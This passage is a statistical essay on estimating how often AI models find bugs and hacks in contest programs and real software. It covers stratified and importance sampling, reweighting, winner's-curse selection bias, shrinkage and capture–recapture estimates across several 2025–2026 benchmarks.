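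The design in the last row is more useful to a team that wants both to find bugs and to estimate a rate. It assigns half the draws by past hacks and spreads the other half evenly over the site. The team can expect almost twice as many finds as from a sample drawn in proportion to size, with only a slightly larger standard error. Each program's inclusion probability must account for both ways it could have entered the sample.

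Reserving some draws for uniform sampling also limits the weights. If a share α of the draws is uniform, no program's weight can exceed 1/α times its weight in a fully uniform sample of the same total size. Here α is 1/2, and the largest weight is 133, compared with 67 for a uniform sample of 60. The team can also report the rate from the uniform half separately as a check on the reweighted figure.

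Neyman allocation is awkward to use because the evaluator needs $S_h$ before drawing the sample. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes a pilot in which the evaluator queries the model a few times on each question, estimates how much its performance varies, and allocates the remaining queries accordingly.

Pilots work poorly when finds are rare. If a stratum's pilot produces no finds, the stratum's estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no further draws. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses pilots of ten draws and avoids the zero by estimating the rate as $(X+\tfrac12)/(m+1)$ after $X$ successes in $m$ draws. With no finds in ten draws, the estimate is 4.5%.

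On the invented site, three pilots of ten draws each would use half the budget. The pilot for C would find nothing 90% of the time, and all three pilots would find nothing about one time in five. In that case, the evaluator would treat the three problems as equally variable and allocate the remaining draws almost exactly by size. *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps adjusting the allocation as results arrive, but its early draws would also produce few finds.

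### Letting a cheaper model guide the draws

Active testing means choosing which items to test so that a small number of results gives a good estimate of a model's score on the full set. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose questions using a weaker model, which answers every question ten times. They sort the questions into five strata by how much the weaker model's answers differ in meaning, and sample more heavily where its answers were less consistent. The stronger model, whose score they want to estimate, answers only the selected questions.

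They repeated the procedure 3,000 times on each of four benchmarks, which had between 198 and 12,032 questions. With 70 selected questions, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling, which means the typical error was up to about 15% smaller. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labelled questions to reach the same precision.

An older approach gives each question its own selection probability and weight. When Liu and colleagues adapted it to written answers, it did not beat uniform sampling. The weaker model was sometimes confident about questions that were difficult for the stronger one. Those questions had low selection probabilities, so when they were sampled, their large weights dominated the estimate.

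Their own allocation is much closer to uniform. The number of draws per question in a stratum is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}+0.75$, where p measures how consistent the weaker model was. The square root is between 0 and 0.5, so apart from rounding, no stratum gets more than 1.67 times as many draws per question as another. Adding 0.75 has much the same effect as reserving part of the budget for uniform draws.

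The method requires a complete list of the items and a run of the cheaper model on all of them. That could be affordable on UOJ. At the token counts and prices that Xu and colleagues give, one attempt by Gemini-3-pro-preview costs about 400 times as much as one by GPT-OSS-120B. Ten attempts by GPT-OSS-120B at each of 10,000 programs would cost about $63, as much as ten attempts by Gemini at each of 24 programs.

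The evaluator could then divide the programs into two groups by whether GPT-OSS-120B broke them. Suppose it breaks 4% of the pool, and Gemini would break 90% of those programs and 4% of the rest. Sampling the two groups in proportion to their size would reduce the variance of Gemini's estimated rate by 41% compared with a simple random sample. Neyman allocation would reduce it by 42%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from dividing the programs well.

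### Keeping every rare case

In some evaluations the rare cases are already known, and the difficulty is that there are too many other cases to test. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can detect money laundering in simulated bank transactions. One of its two test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. The paper keeps every illicit transaction and samples 2,502 legitimate ones, which reduces the number of prompts by a factor of 271 (611 for the other test set). The sampling favours legitimate transactions that simpler classifiers found suspicious, because a language model is more likely to flag those by mistake. The paper then weights each transaction by the inverse of its inclusion probability.

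The weights greatly change the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) with recall (the share of illicit transactions that the model flags). Flagging every transaction gives an F1 of 50.0% on the reduced set but only 0.246% after reweighting to the full set. The seven language models scored between 40.7% and 50.6% without weights and between 0.230% and 0.253% with them. They did about as well as flagging everything, although an unweighted score of 50% could look respectable.

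To check the sampling error, Nitarach and colleagues drew 500 samples for each of several set-ups, using two conventional classifiers whose scores on the full sets they knew. The typical error in F1 was 0.00 to 2.58 percentage points, compared with 4.44 to 7.41 points when they sampled the legitimate transactions uniformly and applied the appropriate weights. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals were 27 to 55 points wide on average.

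Large weights probably explain much of that width. The sample for the first test set includes 363 suspicious-looking legitimate transactions with a weight of one. The other 2,139 legitimate transactions represent about 1,014,000, or 474 each. One false alarm among them therefore counts as 474, in a set with only 1,251 illicit transactions.

This design needs the correct label for every transaction in advance. It won't work for finding zero-day bugs, because nobody knows which accepted programs are faulty.

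### Reweighting the model's answers

The same principle can help estimate p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, when p is tiny. Importance sampling draws answers from a distribution q in which successes are more common, then weights each answer by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under q. The estimate is unbiased if q can produce every answer that the original model can.

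In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model and reweight the results. On most of 313 harmful requests, 1,000 answers from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with 500 being enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They can also blend the original model's word probabilities into the altered model's, so that every answer the original could give remains possible.

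For bug finding, an evaluator could add a hint to the prompt and reweight the answers to estimate the success rate without the hint. This would be most useful for predicting pass@k at very large k. The method requires the probability of each complete answer under both prompts, which many commercial services don't provide. The weights could also be extreme, because each is the ratio of those two probabilities and so is a product over every token in the answer. GPT-OSS-120B's hacking answers on UOJ-Bench average 5,700 tokens.

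*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier applied importance sampling to a model's inputs. Wu and Hilton estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 for very small language models. They allowed each method 65,536 model calls and checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling did better than the alternatives they tried, but it depends on finding inputs that cause the rare output, so it is likely to fail when such inputs are hard to find. It also needs an exact mathematical description of how inputs arise, which does not exist for the programs that people write.

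In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't need a second distribution. They generate many answers side by side, pause at intervals, and sort the unfinished answers into groups. They make more copies of answers in groups that seem likely to lead to the rare result, and give each copy a smaller weight so that the group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups. They use the model's internal activations to judge which unfinished answers are promising, so their version of the method needs access to the model itself.

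### What UOJ-Bench would need to publish

Reweighting the hack-weighted sample requires four counts for each problem j: the accepted submissions available when Xu and colleagues drew the sample ($N_j$), the programs they drew ($d_j$), the programs that survived re-judging ($m_j$) and the programs the model broke ($x_j$). The Hájek estimate for the problems in the sample is then

$$\hat{r}=\frac{\sum_j (N_j/d_j)\,x_j}{\sum_j (N_j/d_j)\,m_j}.$$

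Xu and colleagues would also have to confirm that they sampled at random from each problem's accepted submissions. If they took the newest ones, for example, $N_j/d_j$ would be the wrong weight.

Outsiders could reconstruct part of this. Deng and colleagues loaded the released programs with known errors onto their own copy of the judge, and outsiders can count the 1,046 covert errors by problem to get the intended number of draws. UOJ makes its users' submissions public, so anyone can count the accepted ones. But that count has changed since the draw, because people keep submitting programs and hacks keep removing them, so it would help to know the date of the draw.

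A file with one row per program would be better than totals by problem. Each row could list the submission's identifier, its problem, and the numbers of attempts and successes. Other researchers could then recalculate pass@k for smaller k, group the errors by problem and remove near-copies.

A reader with the same file for the uniform sample could test the weights. Some of that sample's 4,854 programs belong to problems that also appear in the hack-weighted sample, and their discovery rate should match the reweighted rate, apart from sampling error. The remaining programs come from problems that the hack-weighted sample could never include, so their discovery rate can be estimated only from the uniform sample.

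Reweighting might not improve much on the 4.12%. In a problem with one hack and 2,000 accepted submissions, each of the five sampled programs would have a weight of 400. In a problem with ten hacks and 100 accepted submissions, the weight would be 2. If weights on UOJ vary that widely, the effective size of the hack-weighted sample is far below 5,060, and the uniform sample is still the better source for the site's overall rate.

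## When the results decide which cases are counted

Xu and colleagues used hack-weighting to choose programs by a feature they knew before running the model, so reweighting could in principle undo the selection. Selection is harder to correct when an evaluator uses the model's results to decide which cases to report.

In UOJ-Bench, Xu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B broke over 5% of the accepted submissions on around 30 problems, and over 10% on around 20. They picked those problems because the model did well on them, and it may have done well partly by chance.

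### How chance puts a problem on the list

Take a problem with a true discovery rate of 2%, meaning that the model would break 2% of all its accepted submissions. An evaluator who samples 50 of them finds one broken program on average. The observed rate is above 5% if there are at least three, and the probability of that is

$$1-\left[0.98^{50}+50(0.02)(0.98^{49})+\binom{50}{2}(0.02^2)(0.98^{48})\right]\approx 7.8\%.$$

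Among 100 such problems, about eight would therefore qualify by luck. Their observed rates would average 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. This is the winner's curse, the upward bias of an estimate reported because it came out high. If the evaluator drew new programs for the same eight problems, the average would fall back to about 2%, an effect called regression to the mean.

Dividing by inclusion probabilities doesn't help here. The Horvitz–Thompson proof treats each result as fixed and only the draw as random, but in this case the same lucky finds raise a problem's measured rate and put the problem on the list. Correct weights would make up for the 92 missing problems but still give an average of 6.5%. The evaluator also doesn't know the weights, because a problem's chance of qualifying depends on its true rate. That chance is 7.8% for a true rate of 2% and 89% for a true rate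 of 10%.

Small samples make the bias worse. A problem with one past hack has at most five programs in the hack-weighted sample, so a single find gives a rate of at least 20%, which is enough to qualify for both lists.

| Programs sampled | Chance of a rate above 5% | Chance of a rate above 10% | Lowest rate that exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 20% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.6% | 10% |
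| 25 | 8.9% | 1.3% | 8% |
| 50 | 7.8% | 0.05% | 6% |

The true rate is 2% in every row. The second column rises and falls because the number of finds has to be a whole number. A problem with five programs is about 200 times as likely as one with 50 to get onto the 10% list by luck.

### What the 30 problems show

Xu and colleagues plot the rate for each problem with a 90% confidence interval. They interpret the large differences between problems as a sign that some have weaker tests and therefore more hidden errors. But the intervals can be very wide. An exact 90% interval runs from 1.7% to 14.8% for three broken programs out of 50, and from 1% to 66% for one out of five.

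Intervals of this kind also don't account for the selection. With 50 programs and a true rate of 2%, an exact 90% interval contains the true rate 98% of the time. Among the problems with a measured rate above 5%, the interval contains the true rate only 77% of the time.

If UOJ's checks are sound, the model exposed bugs in over 5% of the sampled programs on each listed problem, which is a good reason for UOJ's administrators to look at those problems' tests. But the model might not break over 5% of the other accepted programs for the same problems. The tests also aren't necessarily weak, since a problem's bugs may be easier for the model to find.

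The number of listed problems, unlike their average rate, could be too low. A problem with a true rate of 8% has a 23% chance of showing 5% or less in a sample of 50. The winner's curse doesn't affect UOJ-Bench's overall discovery rates, because they count every sampled program, including those for problems where the model found nothing.

Luck probably explains little of the 10% list if the counts come from the larger number of attempts, at which the model broke over 10% of the whole sample, or more than 506 programs. No problem has more than 50 programs in the sample, so at least 3,560 of the 5,060 programs belong to problems with a rate of 5% or less, and those problems contribute at most 178 broken programs. The 20 problems at the top would then have an average rate of at least 28%, which is far too high to be luck if most of their true rates were near 2%. This argument fails if the counts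 come from ten attempts, at which the model broke only 269 programs. Xu and colleagues credit repeated attempts for the result but don't state k for these counts.

Regression to the mean could also mislead a judge's administrators when they try to fix the listed problems. If they strengthen the tests for the 30 worst problems and then measure again, the average rate will probably fall even if the new tests catch nothing. They could check for this by comparing those problems with similar ones on the list that they left alone.

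### Other ways to select on results

The same bias can enter a pass@k evaluation at several points. These invented examples show its direction, with p as the chance that one attempt succeeds:

| What the evaluator does | Example | True value | Average reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only programs that the model broke at least once in ten attempts | Every program has p = 5% | pass@1 of 5% | 12.5% |
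| Drops programs that the model broke in all ten attempts | Every program has p = 90% | pass@1 of 90% | 85% |
| Reruns only the failures and counts either success | Every program has p = 50% | pass@1 of 50% | 75% |
| Reruns only the successes and counts those that repeat | Every program has p = 50% | pass@1 of 50% | 25% |
| Reports the best of five equally good settings | 1,000 separate programs per setting | 4% | 4.7% |
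| Compares two equal models at two values of k and reports the larger lead | Each lead has an independent standard error of 2 points | No lead | 1.1 points |

Some of these procedures correctly estimate a different quantity. Rerunning only the failures gives pass@2, so the 75% is unbiased if the evaluator reports it as pass@2. Similarly, counting a program as broken if any of five models breaks it measures what the five can do together. But taking the highest of five separate rates and presenting it as one model's ability creates bias.

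Pass@k never falls as k grows, so reporting the largest k gives a higher number without biasing the estimate, though it takes more attempts per program. Bias arises when an evaluator compares two models' curves and then reports the k where one is furthest ahead. This bias would usually be smaller than in the table, because the rates at different k come from the same attempts and so have correlated errors.

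Filtering can also change the average difficulty of the cases counted. Xu and colleagues split the results on known covert errors by whether the model had solved the underlying problem itself. GPT-OSS-120B broke 33.33% of the programs for problems it had solved and 17.04% of the rest, against 20.17% overall. Dropping the unsolved problems would raise its reported rate by 13 percentage points. Most of that increase would probably persist if the evaluator ran the model again, because the remaining programs are easier for it to break.

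### Questions chosen because models failed them

A benchmark that keeps only questions that some models failed is biased against those models, and can also be biased against related models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured this effect in a test of grammar in 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences with and without errors, and the models had to say whether each sentence contained an error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of a panel of five models misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues then chose 100 qualifying sentences per language, mostly those that the most models had misjudged.

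To see how much this hurt each developer's models, they ran a leave-one-family-out check:

1. They set aside one developer's panel model, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.
2. They kept only the sentences that had tricked at least two of the other four, so that these sentences would have qualified without it.
3. They rescored every model on the remaining sentences.
4. They compared the average change for that developer's models with the average change for all the others.

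The scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. A positive shift means that the original selection had lowered the scores of that developer's models.

| Developer | Sentences kept, out of 3,000 | Shift relative to other models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2,196 | +0.113 | 0.094 to 0.133 |
| DeepSeek | 2,198 | +0.069 | 0.058 to 0.079 |
| xAI | 2,299 | +0.068 | 0.060 to 0.077 |
| Google | 2,405 | +0.022 | 0.013 to 0.032 |
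| OpenAI | 2,298 | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |

The xAI result is the clearest evidence that the bias extends to related models. The panel used Grok 4.1 Fast, which isn't on the leaderboard, so the whole shift comes from newer Grok models that weren't used in the selection. The effect is small for Google and OpenAI, whose strongest models interest most readers more.

The check measures only how the selection affected models relative to one another, not how much harder it made the test for all of them. To measure that, Burkert and colleagues scored five models on 541 sentences that hadn't made it into the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rose from 0.36 to 0.94, and GPT-5.4's rose from −0.16 to 0.68.

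They describe the 541 sentences as having no adversarial selection, but they included only sentences that tricked at most one panel model. This favors sentences that models find easy, which is the opposite of adversarial selection. A model's score on everything the linguists wrote would probably lie between the two figures.

A similar check would be appropriate for a bug-finding benchmark that keeps only programs some models failed to break. It isn't necessary for the known errors in UOJ-Bench, because people found them.

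### Choosing on one half and estimating on the other

Suppose a site has 100 problems, with a true discovery rate of 2% on 80 of them and 10% on the other 20, and an evaluator samples 50 programs for each. If the evaluator lists every problem with an observed rate above 5%, the list will contain about 24 problems. Their observed rates average 9.7%, but their true rates average 7.9%. This gap is the winner's curse, and the evaluator can remove it by using different data to choose the problems and to estimate their rates.

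To split the sample, the evaluator would:

1. Divide each problem's 50 programs at random into two groups of 25.
2. List the problems with a rate above 5% in the first group.
3. Discard the first group's results for those problems.
4. Report their rates in the second group.

This lists about 22 problems on average. Their rates average 11.3% in the first group and 7.4% in the second, which matches the average of their true rates. The second group's rates are unbiased because its programs weren't used to choose the list. However, a list based on 25 programs is less accurate. It includes only about 15 of the 20 problems with high rates, compared with 18 when all 50 programs are used. Each problem's estimated rate is also noisier.

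Using all 50 programs for the choice and drawing 50 new ones for the estimate avoids that loss. On UOJ, ten attempts by GPT-OSS-120B at 50 new programs for each of the 30 problems would cost about $9 at the token counts and prices Xu and colleagues give, if the problems have enough accepted submissions left. The model's hacks on the live site have since removed some faulty programs, which would also lower the rate, so the evaluator would have to judge the new programs by the tests used at the original draw.

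Fresh attempts at the same programs correct the estimated pass@k for those programs, but they don't remove the luck in which programs were drawn. If a program with p = 0.01 broke in the first run, its bug is real but the success was mostly luck, and ten new attempts would break it again only 9.6% of the time. A program with p = 0.3 would almost always break again within ten attempts, so the rate would hardly change even if the evaluator had happened to draw unusually many faulty programs for that problem. An evaluator who wants a rate for the whole problem therefore needs new programs.

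Using old results to choose cases is safe for some purposes, as long as the score comes from new results. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* to make repeated tests of coding agents cheaper. They grouped tasks by whether earlier runs had solved them, took tasks from each group in proportion to its size, and used later runs' results on that subset to estimate their scores on the full benchmark. The grouping reduced the median error by 31% to 51% compared with random subsets.

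Random draws within the groups could still produce errors of up to 35%. Ayyad and colleagues did better by always choosing the tasks whose logs of the agent's actions were most typical of their group. With a tenth of the tasks, the median error stayed below 5% and the runs used about 90% fewer tokens. Because this choice isn't random, the tasks have no inclusion probabilities between 0 and 1 to weight by. The evidence for the method is its success on later runs, including some with different models and agents, but nothing guarantees that the estimate will be right on average for the next agent.

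### Shrinking each problem's rate

Shrinkage corrects the rates without new data by moving each one towards the average for all problems, with larger moves for smaller samples. A beta-binomial model does this by assuming that the problems' true rates follow a Beta curve with parameters α and β, and that the number of finds in each sample varies by chance around the true rate. If the model breaks x of a problem's n programs, the shrunken rate is

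$$\frac{x+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}.$$

This has the same effect as adding α + β imaginary programs to the sample, α of them broken. To fit the curve, the evaluator estimates the mean m and the variance v of the true rates across all problems, including those with no finds. The variance of the observed rates is too large for this purpose, so the evaluator first subtracts the part that sampling noise would produce. Then

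$$\alpha+\beta=\frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1,\qquad \alpha=m(\alpha+\beta).$$

On the invented site, m is 3.6% and v is 0.001024, so α is about 1.2 and α + β is about 33. One broken program out of five gives an observed rate of 20% and a shrunken rate of 5.8%. Ten out of 50 also gives 20%, but its shrunken rate is 13.5%, because ten finds are much harder to explain by luck.

If the true rates really follow the fitted curve, the shrunken rates are right on average for any group of problems that the evaluator picks by their results. Each one is the average true rate of all problems with the same x and n, and choosing a problem because of its x doesn't change that average. The invented site breaks this assumption, since its true rates take only two values. Shrinkage overcorrects there:

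| Method | Problems listed | Average reported rate | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 50 programs to choose and estimate | 24 | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| 25 programs to choose, 25 to estimate | 22 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 50 programs to choose, 50 new ones to estimate | 24 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Same 50 programs, with shrinkage | 24 | 7.3% | 7.9% |

The error is still only a third as large as without the correction. For UOJ-Bench, shrinkage is probably the most practical remedy, because it requires only how many programs were sampled and how many were broken for each problem. It would also stop problems with five programs from dominating the top of the list.

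### Correcting the top of a leaderboard

Leaderboards select on results whenever someone quotes the top score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?* (a different Xu from UOJ-Bench's), estimated how much this inflates the leading scores on 14 benchmarks. They used a bootstrap, a method that imitates the luck of choosing tasks by drawing repeatedly from the tasks already in the benchmark:

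1. Start with N tasks and every system's score on each one.
2. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement. They set m to $N^{0.9}$, rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
3. Rank the systems on those m tasks alone.
4. Subtract the new winner's score on all N tasks from its score on the m tasks. The difference shows how much luck helped it win this draw.
5. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
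6. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because a smaller set of tasks has more luck in it, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Drawing fewer than N tasks in each resample matters when the leading systems are nearly tied. An ordinary bootstrap treats the small gaps between their observed scores as real, although they may be due to chance. With fewer tasks, noise outweighs these gaps, so the systems' ranking changes more often between resamples, as it would if they were equally good.

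SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on fixing 500 real software issues. In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 systems, the correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across all 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50, and seven were larger than one point.

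*SOTA or Luck?* tests its correction in two ways. The first test split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, chose the winner and corrected its score on one half, then rescored it on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. The second test used 100 simulated benchmarks with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified. The winner's average inflation fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical total error fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes bias but leaves most of the random error.

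The bootstrap can overcorrect when the leader is well ahead. In a simulation with two models whose true scores were 50% and 60%, the winner's score was inflated by only 0.008 points on average, but the bootstrap subtracted 0.18. It also treats the models' recorded answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for random variation between attempts.

For UOJ's 30 problems, an evaluator could adapt the bootstrap by redrawing programs within each problem and reapplying the 5% threshold. Shrinkage handles problems with no finds better, because every redraw of such a problem would also have no finds, so the bootstrap would treat its true rate as exactly zero.

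### Fixing the rules before the run

The easiest protection is to write down the choices before the model runs: the programs, the settings, the value of k, the threshold for any list of problems, and the rule for repeating an attempt that failed for technical reasons. For example, according to Ayyad and colleagues, the coding agent framework OpenHands runs its shorter tests on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks drawn with a fixed seed. Every version of the agent therefore gets the same tasks, and nobody can swap them after seeing a score.

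The winner's curse remains under a fixed plan if the plan is to report the best of many results. Suppose an evaluator announces a test of 20 settings, each on its own 1,000 programs. If every setting has a true rate of 4%, the top reported rate will still be about 5.2% on average. To avoid this, the evaluator has to choose one setting in advance as the main result, or reserve new programs for retesting the winner.

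## Discovery rates for bugs in real software

An online judge supplies thousands of programs written for the same tasks and a reference solution for each task, but real software comes with neither. A web server and a video decoder do different jobs, one may have a hundred times as much code as the other, and nobody has a second, trusted version of either that shows how it should handle a strange input. Bugs are also harder to count, because a contest program is only marked as broken or not, while a large project can contain hundreds of separate bugs and nobody knows the total.

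Evaluators usually replace the reference solution with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program during compilation. If the program misuses memory, the checks stop it and produce an error report. Reading past the end of a buffer is wrong in any program, so the check needs no description of the correct output. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent to the makers of Firefox after such checks were real. But a sanitizer doesn't detect when a bank's program calculates the wrong interest, so the resulting rates mostly cover memory errors in languages such as C and C++.

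### 22 finds in 1,748 executables

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) searched enough real programs for bugs to give a discovery rate. They used 431 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of random inputs. The projects had 1,748 entry executables, the programs that pass test inputs to a project's code. An AI agent received the source code, with no hint about where a bug might be, and had to produce an input that crashed the program. Wang and colleagues then examined the crashes by hand and merged duplicates.

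| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| Confirmed zero-days | 7 | 22 | 25 |
| Zero-days per 100 executables | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Zero-days per 100 projects | 1.6 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

GPT-5's rate is therefore 1.3% or 5.1%, depending on the denominator. The 5.1% figure is more useful for estimating how many projects need attention, but it is a maximum because several of the 22 bugs may be in the same project. Someone paying for each search would prefer the 1.3% figure.

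The 1.3% is the number of distinct bugs divided by the number of executables, so it may understate the share of executables in which GPT-5 exposed a zero-day. Two executables from one project can run the same code, so one bug can crash both, and Wang and colleagues would count it once. Their standard prompt asks the agent to stop at the first crash, so each search should expose at most one bug. If GPT-5 searched each executable once, it exposed a confirmed zero-day in at least 22 of them (1.3%) and at most 56 (3.2%).

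The denominator also includes programs in which the model was unlikely to find a bug. The project list contains Caddy and etcd, which are written mostly in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. It also contains a project called oss-fuzz-example. Leaving out such projects would raise the discovery rate even if the model stayed the same.

These results come from 2025 models. Carlini and colleagues describe a larger test at Anthropic, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories, or 8.5 per 100 entry points. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275, or roughly 4 per 100. The most comparable CyberGym figure is GPT-5's 3.2 crashes per 100 executables rather than its 1.3 zero-days, because Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of the crashes came from new or distinct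 bugs.

### Projects that fuzzers had already searched

OSS-Fuzz has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects since 2016. Developers have fixed many of them, so many of the bugs that random inputs expose were already gone from the CyberGym projects. Similar software that nobody had fuzzed would probably have more bugs, and they would be easier to find.

Wang and colleagues also measured the age of nine other zero-days, which agents found by accident while trying to reproduce known bugs. These had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. According to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. So at least some of the nine had probably gone undetected through a long period of fuzzing.

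But choosing fuzzed projects can also raise the discovery rate. These projects come with executables that accept a single test input and build instructions that work with sanitizers, which makes bugs easier to expose and confirm. Many of them read complicated file formats in C or C++, where memory errors are common. An agent testing an ordinary company's software would first have to work out how to run it.

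The overall direction of the bias is therefore unclear. Reweighting can't determine the direction, because software outside OSS-Fuzz had no chance of being included. The 1.3% applies to the versions of these executables that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Estimating what both models missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the number of bugs in a program from the overlap between two searches.

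GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven bugs, or 57%. If it also found 57% of all the bugs, its 22 finds imply a total of 38.5. This simple calculation tends to be too high when the counts are small, and a formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for that. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ finds and m shared ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{B}=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=\frac{8\times 23}{5}-1\approx 36.$$

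The two models found 25 different bugs, so about 11 would remain. This is a rough figure even if the method's assumptions hold. Its standard error is about 8, and one fewer shared bug would have raised the estimate to 45.

The assumptions probably don't hold. The formula works if a bug that one model finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But some bugs are easy for both models. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two models' chances of finding bug i, and let B be the true number of bugs. The expected overlap is the sum of $a_ib_i$, which equals $B(\bar a\bar b+\text{cov}(a,b))$, so in a large sample the simple estimate is approximately

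$$\frac{n_1n_2}{m}\approx\frac{B}{1+\text{cov}(a,b)/(\bar a\bar b)}.$$

If the same bugs tend to be easy for both models, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. An invented population shows how far off it can be:

| | Bugs | GPT-4.1 finds | GPT-5 finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Hard | 180 | 2 | 6 | 0.07 |
| Total | 200 | 7 | 22 | 4.07 |

These are average counts, and they match the real ones almost exactly. Chapman's formula gives about 35 bugs, although there are 200. The overlap comes almost entirely from the easy bugs, so the estimate provides very little information about the hard ones.

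OpenAI made both models, and Wang and colleagues ran both in the same agent framework, OpenHands, so the models probably have similar strengths and blind spots. Bugs that neither model could ever find don't affect the counts. The 36 is therefore best treated as a rough minimum.

### Planting bugs

Bug seeding measures detection probability directly. An evaluator adds known bugs to a program and counts how many the model finds. If the model finds 40 of 100 planted bugs and 10 real ones, and the two kinds are equally hard to find, the program had about 25 real bugs.

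Planted bugs are often easier to find than real ones, so estimating the number of real bugs from them can give too low a figure. Deleting a bounds check leaves an obvious gap, while real bugs have survived the developers' reviews and tests. If a model finds 40% of the planted bugs and 10 real ones, applying the 40% rate gives an estimate of 25 real bugs. But if the model finds only 10% of real bugs, the estimate should be 100.

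Restoring old bugs is more realistic. CyberGym's main benchmark does this with 1,507 past vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, each in a pre-fix version of its project. Without hints, GPT-4.1 exposed the intended bug in 3.5% of cases. It also found seven zero-days in the 1,748 executables. If it was equally good at finding unknown bugs, those executables contained about 7/0.035, or 200, zero-days.

This is over five times the capture–recapture estimate. It is also imprecise, because random variation in the count of seven is enough to give a 95% range of about 80 to 410. The true number could be higher, since fuzzers found all 1,507 old bugs and the remaining ones may be harder to find. It could also be lower, because GPT-4.1 had several chances to find a bug that several executables can reach.

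A model may also have memorized an old bug from its training data. Wang and colleagues compared bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, this time with a description of the bug in the prompt. GPT-4.1's success rate was 9.7% for bugs disclosed before its cutoff and 5.6% for those disclosed after. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 142 newer bugs, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Without the descriptions, GPT-4.1 exposed five of the 142 newer bugs, again 3.5%, so memorization probably doesn't explain the rate used here.

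### Agents and maintainers find different bugs

Evaluators can also test models on bugs that a project's maintainers later fix. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. It used language models to identify 2,457 bugs that were present then and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the January versions for bugs, and one of them, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, also judged which reports matched these fixed bugs.

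GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall, finding 20.8% of the listed bugs. No model had a precision above 8.1%, meaning that at least 91.9% of each model's reports matched nothing on the list. Most of these unmatched reports were real bugs. A panel of language models tried to demonstrate each reported bug and confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports it examined. Paina and colleagues graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 reports for which both reached a conclusion.

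The agents and the maintainers concentrated on different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports but only 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing cases for inputs the software should accept made up 7.7% of the agents' reports and 18.0% of the maintainers' fixes. Even within each kind of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with one another a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

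Capture–recapture therefore gives very different totals depending on which two searches an evaluator compares. A Luna run made 2,774 reports on average, and about 57% of one run's reports also appeared in another, so comparing two Luna runs gives an estimate of roughly 2,774/0.57, or 4,900 bugs. Luna found only 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs, so comparing Luna with the maintainers gives an estimate of 2,774/0.076, or about 36,500.

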